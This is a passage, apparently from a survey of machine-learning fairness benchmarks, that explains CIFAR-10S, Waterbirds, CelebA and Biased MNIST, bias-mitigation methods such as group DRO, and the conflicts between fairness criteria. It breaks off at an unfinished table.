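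Adding the scores brings in the other classifier, which was trained on 4,750 trucks, and cancels the two classifiers' opposite biases. Ships make up 19% of the colour classifier's training images and 1% of the grey classifier's, and the percentages are reversed for trucks. The scores behave roughly like logarithms of probabilities, so adding them is like multiplying the probabilities. Both classes then get the same factor, 0.19 × 0.01, so neither is favoured. The cancellation is exact only because CIFAR-10S is symmetrical. If one class were split 95 to 5 and another 70 to 30, the products would differ.

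Domain-independent training beat standard training at every level of skew that Wang and colleagues tested, most clearly when the skew was strong. When they replaced the grey images with pictures of the same classes from ImageNet, another large photo collection, standard training scored 79.4% and domain-independent training 83.5%. Oversampling scored 78.6%, slightly below standard training, because the network memorised the few ImageNet pictures that it saw repeatedly in some classes.

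The method performs much worse with less data. *Fair Visual Recognition in Limited Data Regime using Self-Supervision and Self-Distillation* (2021) tests it on a smaller version of CIFAR-10S, where accuracy on colour images drops to 59.25% and the bias score rises by 575%, though only from 0.004 to about 0.027. By comparison, the joint classifier reached 41.47% accuracy and a bias score of 0.232.

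Even with the full data, the winning method scored 92.4% on colour images, while the network trained only on grey images scored 93.0%, so discarding the colour would have worked better. No such operation removes gender from a photograph the way one line of code removes colour. The researchers concede that the analogy between the two "wears thin", since gender is more fluid than a choice between two forms, harder to recognise, and visible in far more complicated ways.

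### Dividing by the training frequency

The joint classifier in the table has 20 outputs, one for each combination of class and form, such as "ship, colour". Its correction, called prior shift, assumes that the test set is uniform.

Let x be the image, y the class and d the form. The network's output estimates the probability of each combination under the training distribution. By Bayes' rule,

P_train(y, d | x) ∝ P_train(x | y, d) × P_train(y, d).

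The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The last factor is the frequency of the combination in the training data, and the one before it measures how typical the image is of that combination. The same rule holds for the test distribution. Now assume that colour ships look the same in training and testing, and likewise for every other combination, so that P(x | y, d) does not change. Only the frequencies then differ, and

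P_test(y, d | x) ∝ P_train(y, d | x) × P_test(y, d) / P_train(y, d).

In a uniform test set, P_test(y, d) is 1/20 for every combination. This constant doesn't change which combination scores highest, so the program can divide each output by its training frequency.

Those frequencies are 4,750 / 50,000 = 0.095 for an aligned combination and 250 / 50,000 = 0.005 for a conflicting one. Suppose the network sees a colour photograph and gives 0.6 to "ship, colour" and 0.1 to "truck, colour". The corrected scores are

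- ship: 0.6 / 0.095 ≈ 6.3
- truck: 0.1 / 0.005 = 20.

The prediction changes to "truck". Colour ships were 19 times as common as colour trucks in training, yet the network rated "ship" only six times as likely as "truck", so the picture itself must have looked more like a truck than a ship.

To choose a class, the program adds up the corrected scores for each class's colour and grey versions. This gave 90.3%, against 87.3% with the raw outputs. The correction also beat Reducing Bias Amplification, an earlier method that reached 88.6%. That method adjusts predictions across the whole test set until their proportions match a chosen target, so it needs the complete set before it can make its first prediction. Applying it on top of the correction raised the result only to 90.4%.

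But "truck" is the better answer only if colour trucks are as common as colour ships in the test set. If the test images had come from the same distribution as the training images, and the network's probabilities had been accurate, six out of seven such ship-or-truck cases would have been ships, and the correction would have got most of them wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the general formula needs the test frequencies, and they supply them by assuming a uniform test, which gives the method important information about the test set.

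Many other methods have the same advantage, though less explicitly. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared different ways of dividing training data into groups and reweighting them. Models scored better when the division allowed reweighting to bring the training data closer to the uniform test distribution, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. They add that, in practice, developers would rarely know how the frequencies will change.

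### Reasons for giving every group equal weight

Uniform test sets have become common in this literature. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021) trained more than 85,000 models with 19 methods and tested them on data in which every combination of attributes is equally frequent. With three colours and three shapes, each of the nine combinations makes up a ninth of the test data. They used the same test distribution for three kinds of training bias: a correlation between two attributes, the scarcity of an attribute value, and its absence. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the same design.

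One argument for a uniform test set is that the attribute alone no longer helps predict the class, as with the attribute model in the first section. In CIFAR-10S, a program that used only whether an image was in colour or greyscale, and guessed among the five likely classes, would be right 19% of the time on a random split of the training data. On the uniform test set it would be right 10% of the time, the same as random guessing, so any accuracy a network achieves above 10% must come from the objects in the pictures.

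Test accuracy rises when a network gets better at recognising objects, not only when it becomes less biased, so Wang and colleagues' claim that accuracy "directly represents model bias" in their tasks is too strong. In their own results, averaging the predictions of two ordinary networks with no treatment for bias gave 89.6%, more than oversampling, and averaging five gave 90.0%, nearly as much as the corrected joint classifier. The bias score is therefore useful alongside accuracy, although it is also an average. In 2026, Moslemi and colleagues evaluated CIFAR-10S using the largest gap in equalised odds, which shows when a single class is badly affected even if the other nine are not.

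Equal weights also make the score more sensitive to rare groups. The ten conflicting groups make up 5% of a random split and 50% of the uniform test, so a method that raises accuracy on all of them by ten points raises the random-split score by half a point and the uniform score by five. With standard training on digits, Alloula and colleagues measured 94% accuracy on validation data with the same bias as the training data, and 70% on a uniform test. On celebrity faces, accuracy fell from 95% to 87%.

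The remaining argument is practical. To test or reweight for a particular deployment, developers need to know how often each combination occurs there, and they usually don't. Wiles and colleagues note that researchers often assume equal frequencies instead, "to avoid bias and improve fairness". This makes results comparable between laboratories, and researchers don't have to justify an estimate of how many trucks are grey. But equal frequencies are a convention, and when the data are about people, the true frequencies can matter a great deal.

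### What equal base rates hide

In a uniform test set, the base rate is the same for every value of the attribute. This removes the best-known conflict in the study of fairness, between equalised odds, demographic parity and predictive parity.

Let b be the base rate of a demographic group, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate. The share of the demographic group that receives a positive prediction, called the selection rate, is

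selection rate = b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR.

The share of those positive predictions that are correct, called precision, is

precision = b × TPR / selection rate.

If a model satisfies equalised odds and b is the same for both demographic groups, every term on the right is equal across the groups, so the selection rates and precisions are equal too. A model that satisfies equalised odds on a uniform test set therefore also satisfies demographic parity and predictive parity.

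Suppose a bank's classifier approves, among both men and women, 90% of the applicants who would repay a loan and 10% of those who would not. If half of each group would repay, all three criteria hold. The table shows what happens if only 20% of the women would repay.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Men, base rate 50% | Women, base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 500 | 200 |
| Approved and would repay | 450 | 180 |
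| Approved and would default | 50 | 80 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 26% |
| Precision | 90% | about 69% |

The classifier treats repayers and defaulters exactly as before, so equalised odds still holds. Demographic parity and predictive parity both fail.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, subtract one selection rate from the other. Under equalised odds, the result is

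gap in selection rates = (difference in base rates) × (TPR − FPR).

In the example, this is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, or 24 percentage points. The gap vanishes only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the classifier approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, so it does no better than chance. A better classifier has a larger gap, and a perfect one would approve 50% of the men and 20% of the women.

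Bargh and colleagues illustrate the choice with an invented bank that screens mortgage applications. About 33% of its experienced workers and 10% of its young workers would repay on time. Passing 30% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in each group satisfies both criteria but makes the screening useless. If the bank passes 70% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in each group, 43% of experienced workers and 34% of young workers pass. The bank can pass 30% of each group overall while passing 70% of repayers, but it then passes 10% of experienced defaulters and about 26% of young ones.

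A model can meet the other two criteria if it gives up equalised odds, but its true-positive rates (TPRs) may then differ widely between groups. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, start from the identity precision × selection rate = TPR × base rate, in which each side is the share of all people who are true positives. If precision and selection rate are equal across demographic groups, the TPRs must therefore be inversely proportional to the base rates. If 50% of men and 20% of women would repay, the bank could approve at most 40% of the men who would repay, even if it approved every woman who would.

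The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the program, replied that high-risk ratings were correct equally often for both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that these findings are compatible. Rearranging the definitions gives

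FPR = b / (1 − b) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR.

In the data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. By the formula, even if precision and TPR were equal for both groups, the false-positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Adjusting the program could not remove this difference without making precision or TPR unequal. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) extends this kind of result from yes-or-no predictions to numerical scores.

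Someone who builds a loan or sentencing program has to decide which of these criteria to give up. This choice doesn't arise with a uniform test set. Wang and colleagues rightly say that one advantage of CIFAR-10S is that fairness and accuracy don't conflict there, but this is a property of the balanced data. Garg and colleagues point out that when base rates differ, even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity.

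Equalised odds does not depend on the proportions of the groups, so it can carry over from the test to real use if each group's members in the test resemble its members in real use. The selection rates and precisions do not carry over, so developers would have to recalculate them using the base rates where they plan to use the model.

### Celebrity faces with gender reweighted

Wang and colleagues also tried their methods on CelebA, the source of the hair-colour benchmark in the next section. The networks had to recognise characteristics such as smiling or baldness, many of which are much more common in one gender. On average, 80% of the people with a given characteristic had the same gender.

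The test set cannot show each celebrity as both a man and a woman, so the researchers balanced it with weights. If 80 women and 20 men have a characteristic, each woman gets a weight of 0.625 and each man a weight of 2.5, which gives both groups a total weight of 50. The researchers reweighted only the people who have the characteristic, so gender and label are fully independent only if women also make up half of the people without it.

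Weighting can make the test set uniform only if every group has at least one member. The researchers dropped five of the 39 characteristics, including moustaches and goatees, because the data lacked at least one of the four combinations of gender and label.

The score was mean average precision, which measures how well a network ranks people with a characteristic above people without it.

| Method | Weighted mean average precision | Bias amplification |
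|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.7% | 0.010 |
| Adversarial, confusion loss | 71.9% | 0.019 |
| Joint classifier, uncorrected | 73.8% | 0.007 |
| Domain-independent, summed scores | 76.3% | −0.035 |
| Oversampling | 77.6% | −0.061 |

Adversarial training again did worse than standard training, and domain-independent training again did better, improving results on 24 of the 34 characteristics, including all of those with a gender skew above 80%. But oversampling, which had barely helped on CIFAR-10S, did best. Wang and colleagues attribute this to men and women in these photographs resembling each other more than, say, CIFAR and ImageNet pictures do, to the milder skew, and to the dataset being large enough that memorising a few repeated images is less of a risk. The explanation is plausible and fits their earlier experiments, but they offered it after seeing the result. Wiles and colleagues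 likewise found no method that was consistently best across datasets and kinds of bias, so a ranking on coloured and grey objects is weak evidence about which method to use for images of people.

The last column of the table compares the share of the more common gender among the network's positive predictions with its share among the people who really have the characteristic. If women make up 80% of those people, a value of −0.061 means that they make up about 74% of the people the network picks out. Wang and colleagues welcome negative values because they want to break the link between gender and the characteristic. But a network that made no mistakes would score zero, so a negative value on these unweighted counts requires errors. Predictions cannot both match the real proportions and move towards equal ones, a conflict that is hidden when base rates are equal.

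The researchers write that their work leaves many of the underlying ethical questions open. They name three: what to do if the attribute, such as gender, does not fall into discrete categories, what happens if developers fail to notice the unwanted correlation before training, and what happens when other systems use the predictions to make decisions.

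## Bird backgrounds and hair colour: scoring the worst group

Weighting every group equally is a convention, and the resulting average can still hide a failure in one group. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) therefore scored each model by its accuracy on its worst group. They built a new bird dataset, Waterbirds, and turned the CelebA photographs into a hair-colour task. Both are now standard benchmarks.

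### The two datasets

To make the Waterbirds dataset, the researchers cut birds out of photographs in which annotators had outlined them, and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds show oceans or lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land.

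In the CelebA task, the network classifies people as blond or dark-haired, and gender is the attribute. "Dark" means any hair that is not blond.

| Waterbirds group | Training images | CelebA group | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | Dark-haired women | 71,629 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | Dark-haired men | about 67,000 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | Blond women | about 23,000 |
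| Waterbirds on land | 56 | Blond men | 1,387 |
| Total | 4,795 | Total | 162,770 |

The Waterbirds sizes are from *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). The two rounded CelebA figures follow from the shares of women and of blond people that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give in *Change is Hard*, a large comparison of methods. They also measured how strongly attribute and label are associated, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 0.87 for Waterbirds and 0.31 for CelebA. Nearly all blond people in CelebA are women, but dark hair is a weak indicator of gender. Dark-haired women are the largest group, although they break the pattern of blond women and dark-haired men. The terms "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting" therefore fit CelebA poorly, and most papers treat blond men as the minority group.

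Sagawa and colleagues could generate as many combinations of bird and background as they liked, so they put half of each class of test birds on each background. The Waterbirds test set is therefore unbiased but not uniform, since landbirds outnumber waterbirds. For CelebA, they used the official test split, in which gender and hair colour are still correlated.

Average accuracy on Waterbirds depends on how the groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues weighted them by their shares of the training data, which imitates testing on the training distribution, and standard training scored 97.3%. Yang and colleagues averaged over the test images without reweighting and got 84.1%. Most of that gap probably comes from the weighting.

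### Why score the worst group

Suppose a model's accuracy on group g is a_g, and the group makes up a share q_g of the cases in real use. If there are m groups, the model's average accuracy in use is

q_1 × a_1 + q_2 × a_2 + … + q_m × a_m.

A model's average accuracy over a mixture of groups is lowest when the mixture contains only the worst group, so its accuracy on any mixture is at least its worst-group accuracy. This bound doesn't require guessing the proportions in advance, as the uniform test set and the prior-shift correction of the previous section do. It holds only if the cases within each group stay the same. For example, a model that recognises 90% of the test set's waterbirds on land may recognise fewer if the species change.

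The next table shows how the three scores can disagree. The accuracies are invented, and the shares are those of the Waterbirds training set.

| | Share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 99% | 90% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 97% | 88% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 92% | 88% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 70% | 84% |
| Average accuracy | | 98.0% | 89.4% |
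| Unbiased accuracy | | 89.5% | 87.5% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 70% | 84% |

Model A has higher average and unbiased accuracy, but model B has higher worst-group accuracy. If model A classified only 60% of the waterbirds on land correctly, its unbiased accuracy would fall to 87.0%, below model B's, and its average accuracy would drop by about 0.1 percentage points.

### Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks for this score directly. Their method is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Instead of the average loss (a measure of error), it minimises the loss of the worst group:

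min over θ of max over g of E_(x,y)∼P_g [ℓ(θ; (x, y))].

Here θ stands for the numbers inside the network, ℓ is the loss on an image x with label y, and P_g is the distribution of group g. During training, the average over the group's training examples replaces the expectation. The method requires a group label for every training example, but the finished network doesn't need one to classify an image.

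The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group g at random, with equal chances, and draw a training example from it.
2. Raise the group's weight according to the loss on that example: q_g ← q_g × exp(η_q × ℓ).
3. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss, in proportion to the group's weight: θ ← θ − η_θ × q_g × ∇ℓ.

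The constants η_q and η_θ set the size of the steps, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. Suppose four groups each have a weight of 0.25, η_q is 0.1, and the network's loss is 2 for an image of a waterbird on land. That group's weight rises to about 0.29, and the other three fall to about 0.24. A group whose losses stay high keeps gaining influence until the network improves on it. Oversampling fixes the weights in advance, regardless of how hard each group turns out to be.

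At first, group DRO made little difference. A large network can fit every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the worst group's training loss falls close to zero and group DRO has almost nothing left to correct. On CelebA, group DRO and standard training both reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy, because what the network had learned about blond men in training did not carry over to new ones.

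The researchers therefore stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by penalising large values in θ or by ending training early. The two methods then made different trade-offs between groups. With a strong penalty, standard training fitted the common groups at the expense of the rare ones, and its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 21.3%, while group DRO reached 84.6%. Adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant, raised group DRO's result to 90.5%. This correction is larger for small groups because they tend to lose more accuracy between training and test.

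After a wider search over settings, the results were as follows.

| Training method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Of the 180 blond men in the CelebA test split, a model trained the standard way classified about 86 correctly, and one trained with group DRO about 160. The group DRO model's average accuracy was two points lower, which on a test set of 19,962 photographs means roughly 400 more mistakes overall, despite 74 fewer on blond men.

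Sagawa and colleagues also tested poorly defined groups. They replaced gender with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which produced 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% for standard training. So a rough stand-in for the attribute can be enough, at least when it is as closely related to gender as lipstick is.

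### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Group labels are expensive to collect, so recent papers sort methods by how many of these labels they use. Some methods need labels for the training set. Others need them only for a smaller validation set, which developers use to choose settings and sometimes for training, and a few methods use none. The table shows worst-group accuracies from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, including those of the paper's own method, POTER.

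| Group labels | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | Group DRO | 90.6% | 89.3% |
| Training and validation | PDE | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| Validation only | JTT | 83.8% | 81.5% |
| Validation only | SSA | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| Validation only | POTER | 90.9% | 90.4% |
| None | Standard training | 62.6% | 47.7% |

PDE (progressive data expansion) starts from a balanced subset of the training data and gradually adds the rest. JTT ("just train twice") trains one network to find examples that are probably from minority groups, then gives those examples more weight when it trains a second network. SSA infers the missing group labels. POTER gives a training image more weight if it resembles validation images of the same class from the minority groups.

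Another well-known method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), trains a network normally and then refits only its last layer on a validation set with groups of equal size. *SAGE* (2026) lists it at 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA.

Methods that use no group labels score lower. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) lists *Learning from Failure*, the two-network method from the section on coloured digits, at 79.1% on Waterbirds, compared with 64.9% for standard training. The method's score was 61.5% when the training set contained no minority birds. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, a version of DFR that balances classes instead of groups reached 89.0% on Waterbirds. No method without group labels scored above 74.1% on CelebA, and *Learning from Failure* scored 53.0% there, below standard training.

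With full labels, group DRO already scored 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA in 2019, and the best scores have hardly changed since. The main progress is that later methods reach them with far fewer labels. Small differences between the top scores mean little. On CelebA, POTER leads group DRO by 1.1 points, or two of the 180 blond men in the test set. Sagawa and colleagues put the sampling error of their own CelebA score at 2.3 points, although comparisons between methods are somewhat more reliable than this suggests because all methods are tested on the same men.

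Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) states that its results are not directly comparable with published ones, because it refits only the last layer and uses a different evaluation set. Scores depend too on the choice of tuning data and on the network's earlier training. Yang and colleagues took a network pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures and trained it on Waterbirds in the standard way, with no correction for bias. It reached 82.7% on the worst group, close to JTT's score in the table.

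Some recent papers make the benchmarks harder. *Optimal Transport Reweighting* gave wrong labels to 30% of the training images. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2% on Waterbirds and from 89.3% to 54.8% on CelebA, because mislabelled images have high losses and the algorithm cannot distinguish them from correctly labelled images that are hard to classify. POTER's fell only to 85.3% and 78.2%.

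*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the make-up of the minority group between training and test, for example by altering the mix of bird species. Most existing methods lost much of their worst-group accuracy, and PDE's fell by about 35% in one test. Worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on average accuracy only if the make-up of each group stays the same, and the standard benchmarks don't test what happens when it changes.

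### Whether the benchmarks agree

If worst-group accuracy on these datasets measured a general ability to ignore spurious correlations, a method that did well on one should do well on the others. Yang and colleagues tested 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models, and released the code as SubpopBench. The methods helped when the main problem was a spurious correlation or a rare class. They helped little when an attribute value was rare, and not at all when some combinations of class and attribute were missing from the training data.

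In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) used these published scores to compare the benchmarks themselves. They count 22 methods in SubpopBench. Across methods, scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA, and were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a dataset of everyday objects, animals and plants in settings such as grass, rock or water. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was second worst on NICO++.

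Averaging over benchmarks is the usual response to such conflicts, but it makes little sense if some of them measure something else. Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark:

- **ERM failure.** Standard training must do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its group accuracies.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods must get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
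- **Convergent validity.** A benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks, and agree less with dissimilar ones.

The last requirement needs a definition of similarity. Mutual information, which appeared in the section on planted bias, captures only how often attribute and label occur together. If the backgrounds in Waterbirds were pure noise, a network could not exploit them, however strong the correlation. Bell and colleagues therefore define a statistic K that depends on the network:

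K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ].

X and Y are the test images and true labels of the worst group. M_ERM is a network trained in the standard way, and M_RW is the same kind of network trained with a loss that weights each example in inverse proportion to the size of its group. If the reweighted network gave the right answer a probability of 0.8 and the standard one gave it 0.2, K would be log 4, or about 1.4. A high K means much of the task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. A K near zero means reweighting makes no difference, and a negative K means it does harm.

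In their checks, K rose as expected when they strengthened the correlation or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. They also built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and it had the same K as the original.

The test of convergent validity measures how quickly the agreement between two benchmarks falls as the difference in K grows. A steeper fall gives a higher value in the last column.

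| Benchmark | K | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| ImageNetBG (object backgrounds) | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
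| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

ImageNetBG fails all three requirements. MultiNLI, on which Sagawa and colleagues also tested group DRO, passes the first two and fails the last. Waterbirds and CelebA pass all three, although Waterbirds probably passes more easily because one of the benchmarks it has to agree with, Citybirds, is a near-copy of it.

Bell and colleagues recommend that practitioners calculate K for their own data and choose the method that does best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. This gave the best result on five of eight datasets, including one tie, but often by less than a percentage point. On Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from different parts of the world, it raised worst-group accuracy from 58.65% to 59.25%.

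The reversal between Waterbirds and NICO++ is weaker evidence than it looks. It rests on one set of scores from *Change is Hard*. For those scores, the researchers had group labels throughout and chose each model by its worst-group accuracy on the test set. In their runs without group labels, DFR was the best method on both datasets. LISA, a method that blends pairs of training examples, led on Waterbirds in Bell and colleagues' own runs.

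NICO++ scores are also noisy. The dataset has 60 classes and six attributes, which makes up to 360 groups, and the lowest score among so many is partly due to chance. Some methods scored exactly 33.3% in all three runs, which is impossible with the intended 50 test images per group. The worst group must have been smaller, so a few images can change the methods' ranking.

The two benchmarks could also be expected to give different results, because some NICO++ groups have no training images, and giving more weight to an empty group has no effect. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so by the researchers' own statistic it is a different kind of test. A good score on Waterbirds is evidence that a method can overcome a strong correlation when a few counterexamples are available, but it is little evidence of how the method handles other kinds of bias.

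Bell and colleagues also argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark. Its gender labels record whether an outside annotator saw a man or a woman, and they think this reinforces views that can harm people who are non-binary or don't conform to gender norms. Researchers have mostly kept using it. For example, *ProME* (2026) and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) both test on Waterbirds and CelebA.

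### From the worst group to fairness

Sagawa and colleagues give two reasons for caring about rare groups. A model that fails on them can be inequitable, and it may rely on misleading shortcuts. Later papers often merge the two reasons. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026), for example, measures worst-group accuracy on both CelebA and UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures of cars with urban or rural backgrounds and objects.

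*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) objects to this use of spurious-correlation datasets. It argues that performance gaps between protected groups are usually subtler and more persistent than links between objects and backgrounds, so a method that removes those links may fail to remove the gaps. It recommends datasets with clear, socially meaningful attributes.

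Waterbirds contains no people, so nobody is treated unfairly when a network mistakes a gull in a forest for a woodpecker. Like the coloured digits, the dataset can show that a method works on a planted correlation, but applying the result to people also requires assuming that their attributes behave like backgrounds.

CelebA does contain people, but predicting their hair colour does not allocate anything to them, such as a loan or a diagnosis. Accuracy is also a poor measure of benefit when predictions do have consequences. In lending, if the worst group were women who would default, raising its accuracy would mean that the bank turned more of them down, which would not help them.

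Another difficulty is that the worst-off group depends on how the groups are defined. Suppose a network is right about 99% of dark-haired men, 48% of blond men, 96% of dark-haired women and 88% of blond women. Blond men are by far the worst group. But only about 2% of the men in CelebA are blond, so the network is right about 98% of men overall and 94% of women. Someone trying to help the worst-off gender would focus on women. Yang and colleagues note that when the attribute alone (here, gender) defines the groups, maximising worst-group performance is the same as minimax fairness, which means minimising the error of the worst-off demographic group. The two goals can differ when the groups are also defined by the label (here, hair colour).

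Yet defining groups partly by label also links worst-group accuracy to equalised odds. For both men and women, accuracy on blond people is the true-positive rate, and accuracy on dark-haired people is one minus the false-positive rate. If worst-group accuracy is w, all four accuracies lie between w and 1, so neither rate can differ between men and women by more than 1 − w. Group DRO's 88.9% on CelebA therefore guarantees gaps of at most 11.1 points, whereas the 47.8% from standard training would allow gaps of up to 52.2 points. Levelling down can close a gap in equalised odds but cannot raise worst-group accuracy.

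The guarantee doesn't extend to predictive parity. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of every group in CelebA correctly, so that worst-group accuracy is 90% and equalised odds holds exactly. About 24% of the women and 2% of the men are blond. The classifier's predictions of "blond" are then correct about 74% of the time for women and about 16% for men. Worst-group accuracy hides this conflict over base rates, described in the previous section, just as a uniform test set does.

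Yang and colleagues found a related trade-off in real methods. Those with higher worst-group accuracy tend to have lower precision in the class where precision is worst. On CelebA, that precision was 76.4% with standard training and 61.5% with group DRO. They consider this alarming for uses such as medical diagnosis, where a false positive can also do harm.

The link to fairness still has a serious case behind it, because judging a model by its worst group resembles the Rawlsian version of fairness from the first section and exposes failures that an average hides, such as the network's failure on blond men. If the label were a disease and the network usually missed it in a rare group of patients, a fairness audit should find that error. Worst-group accuracy can support a claim about fairness when the groups consist of people with a stake in the prediction and a higher score means they are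 better off, but neither Waterbirds nor the hair-colour task meets those conditions.

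## Digits with several biases at once

Each benchmark so far has one known attribute, such as colour, background or gender, and experimenters can balance the test data on it because they have labels for it. If the training data contain other biases, the test data may still contain them after this balancing, and a model that exploits them will still score well.

### Seven attributes in one image

*An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2022) introduced a dataset with several known biases. It is called Biased MNIST, but it is harder than the earlier dataset of that name, which has digits on coloured backgrounds. Each image is a three-by-three grid with a handwritten digit in one cell and distracting shapes in others. Seven attributes vary: the background colour, the digit's colour and position, the shape and colour of the distractors,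 and the pattern and colour of a texture.

Each attribute has ten values, one for each digit. In the training data, an attribute takes the value assigned to the image's digit 70% of the time, and otherwise one of the other nine at random. For example, 70% of the ones are green, and 70% have a purple background. In the test data, each attribute matches the digit only 10% of the time, as it would by chance.

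Seven attributes that each match the digit 70% of the time are a strong cue together, although each is weaker than the cues in earlier benchmarks, which had match rates of 95% or 99.5%. A program could ignore the digit's shape and let each attribute vote for the digit it usually accompanies. If the attributes vary independently within each class, this program would be right about 98% of the time on the training data and 10% of the time on the test data. On a test set that balanced only the background colour and left the other six attributes at 70%, it would still score about 96%.

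### Methods that work on CelebA fail on the digits

Shrestha and colleagues compared standard training with seven correction methods. Five of these use attribute labels during training:

- Upweighting divides the loss on each example by the size of its group.
- Group DRO concentrates on the group with the highest loss.
- RUBi trains a second branch to predict the class from the attribute alone, and gives more weight to examples that this branch gets wrong.
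- *Learning Not to Learn* is the adversarial method from the section on planted bias.
- Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which a single classifier is the best one in every group.

The other two methods do not use attribute labels. *Learning from Failure* uses a deliberately biased network to find bias-conflicting examples. Spectral decoupling penalises the size of the network's outputs so that one dominant feature does not prevent the network from learning the others.

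The methods that need labels received the gender labels on CelebA. On Biased MNIST, they received labels for one attribute at a time, and the scores below are averages over seven such experiments.

| Method | CelebA, unbiased accuracy | Biased MNIST, unbiased accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80.3% | 42.0% |
| Upweighting | 87.4% | 30.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.5% | 27.2% |
| RUBi | 87.2% | 38.9% |
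| *Learning Not to Learn* | 79.2% | 40.6% |
| IRM | 79.8% | 38.7% |
| *Learning from Failure* | 77.8% | 56.6% |
| Spectral decoupling | 88.6% | 41.3% |

Group DRO scored eight points higher than standard training on CelebA but almost fifteen points lower on the digits. *Learning from Failure* was the only method that beat standard training on the digits, and it had the lowest score on CelebA. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus on methods that need no attribute labels. The table supports this less clearly than they suggest, since spectral decoupling, which also needs none, did slightly worse than standard training on the digits.

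The averages also hide large differences between attributes. An earlier version of the paper, *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021), gives the results for each attribute. RUBi scored 49.5% with labels for the distractors' colour and 24.0% with labels for the digit's colour. It beat standard training in four of the seven experiments.

### Correcting one attribute leaves the others

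For each attribute, the researchers compared accuracy on images where the attribute matches the digit with accuracy on images where it does not. A large gap means the network relies on the attribute. The next table shows these gaps for standard training and upweighting that uses labels only for the background colour.

| Attribute | Gap, standard training | Gap, upweighting on background colour |
|---|---|---|
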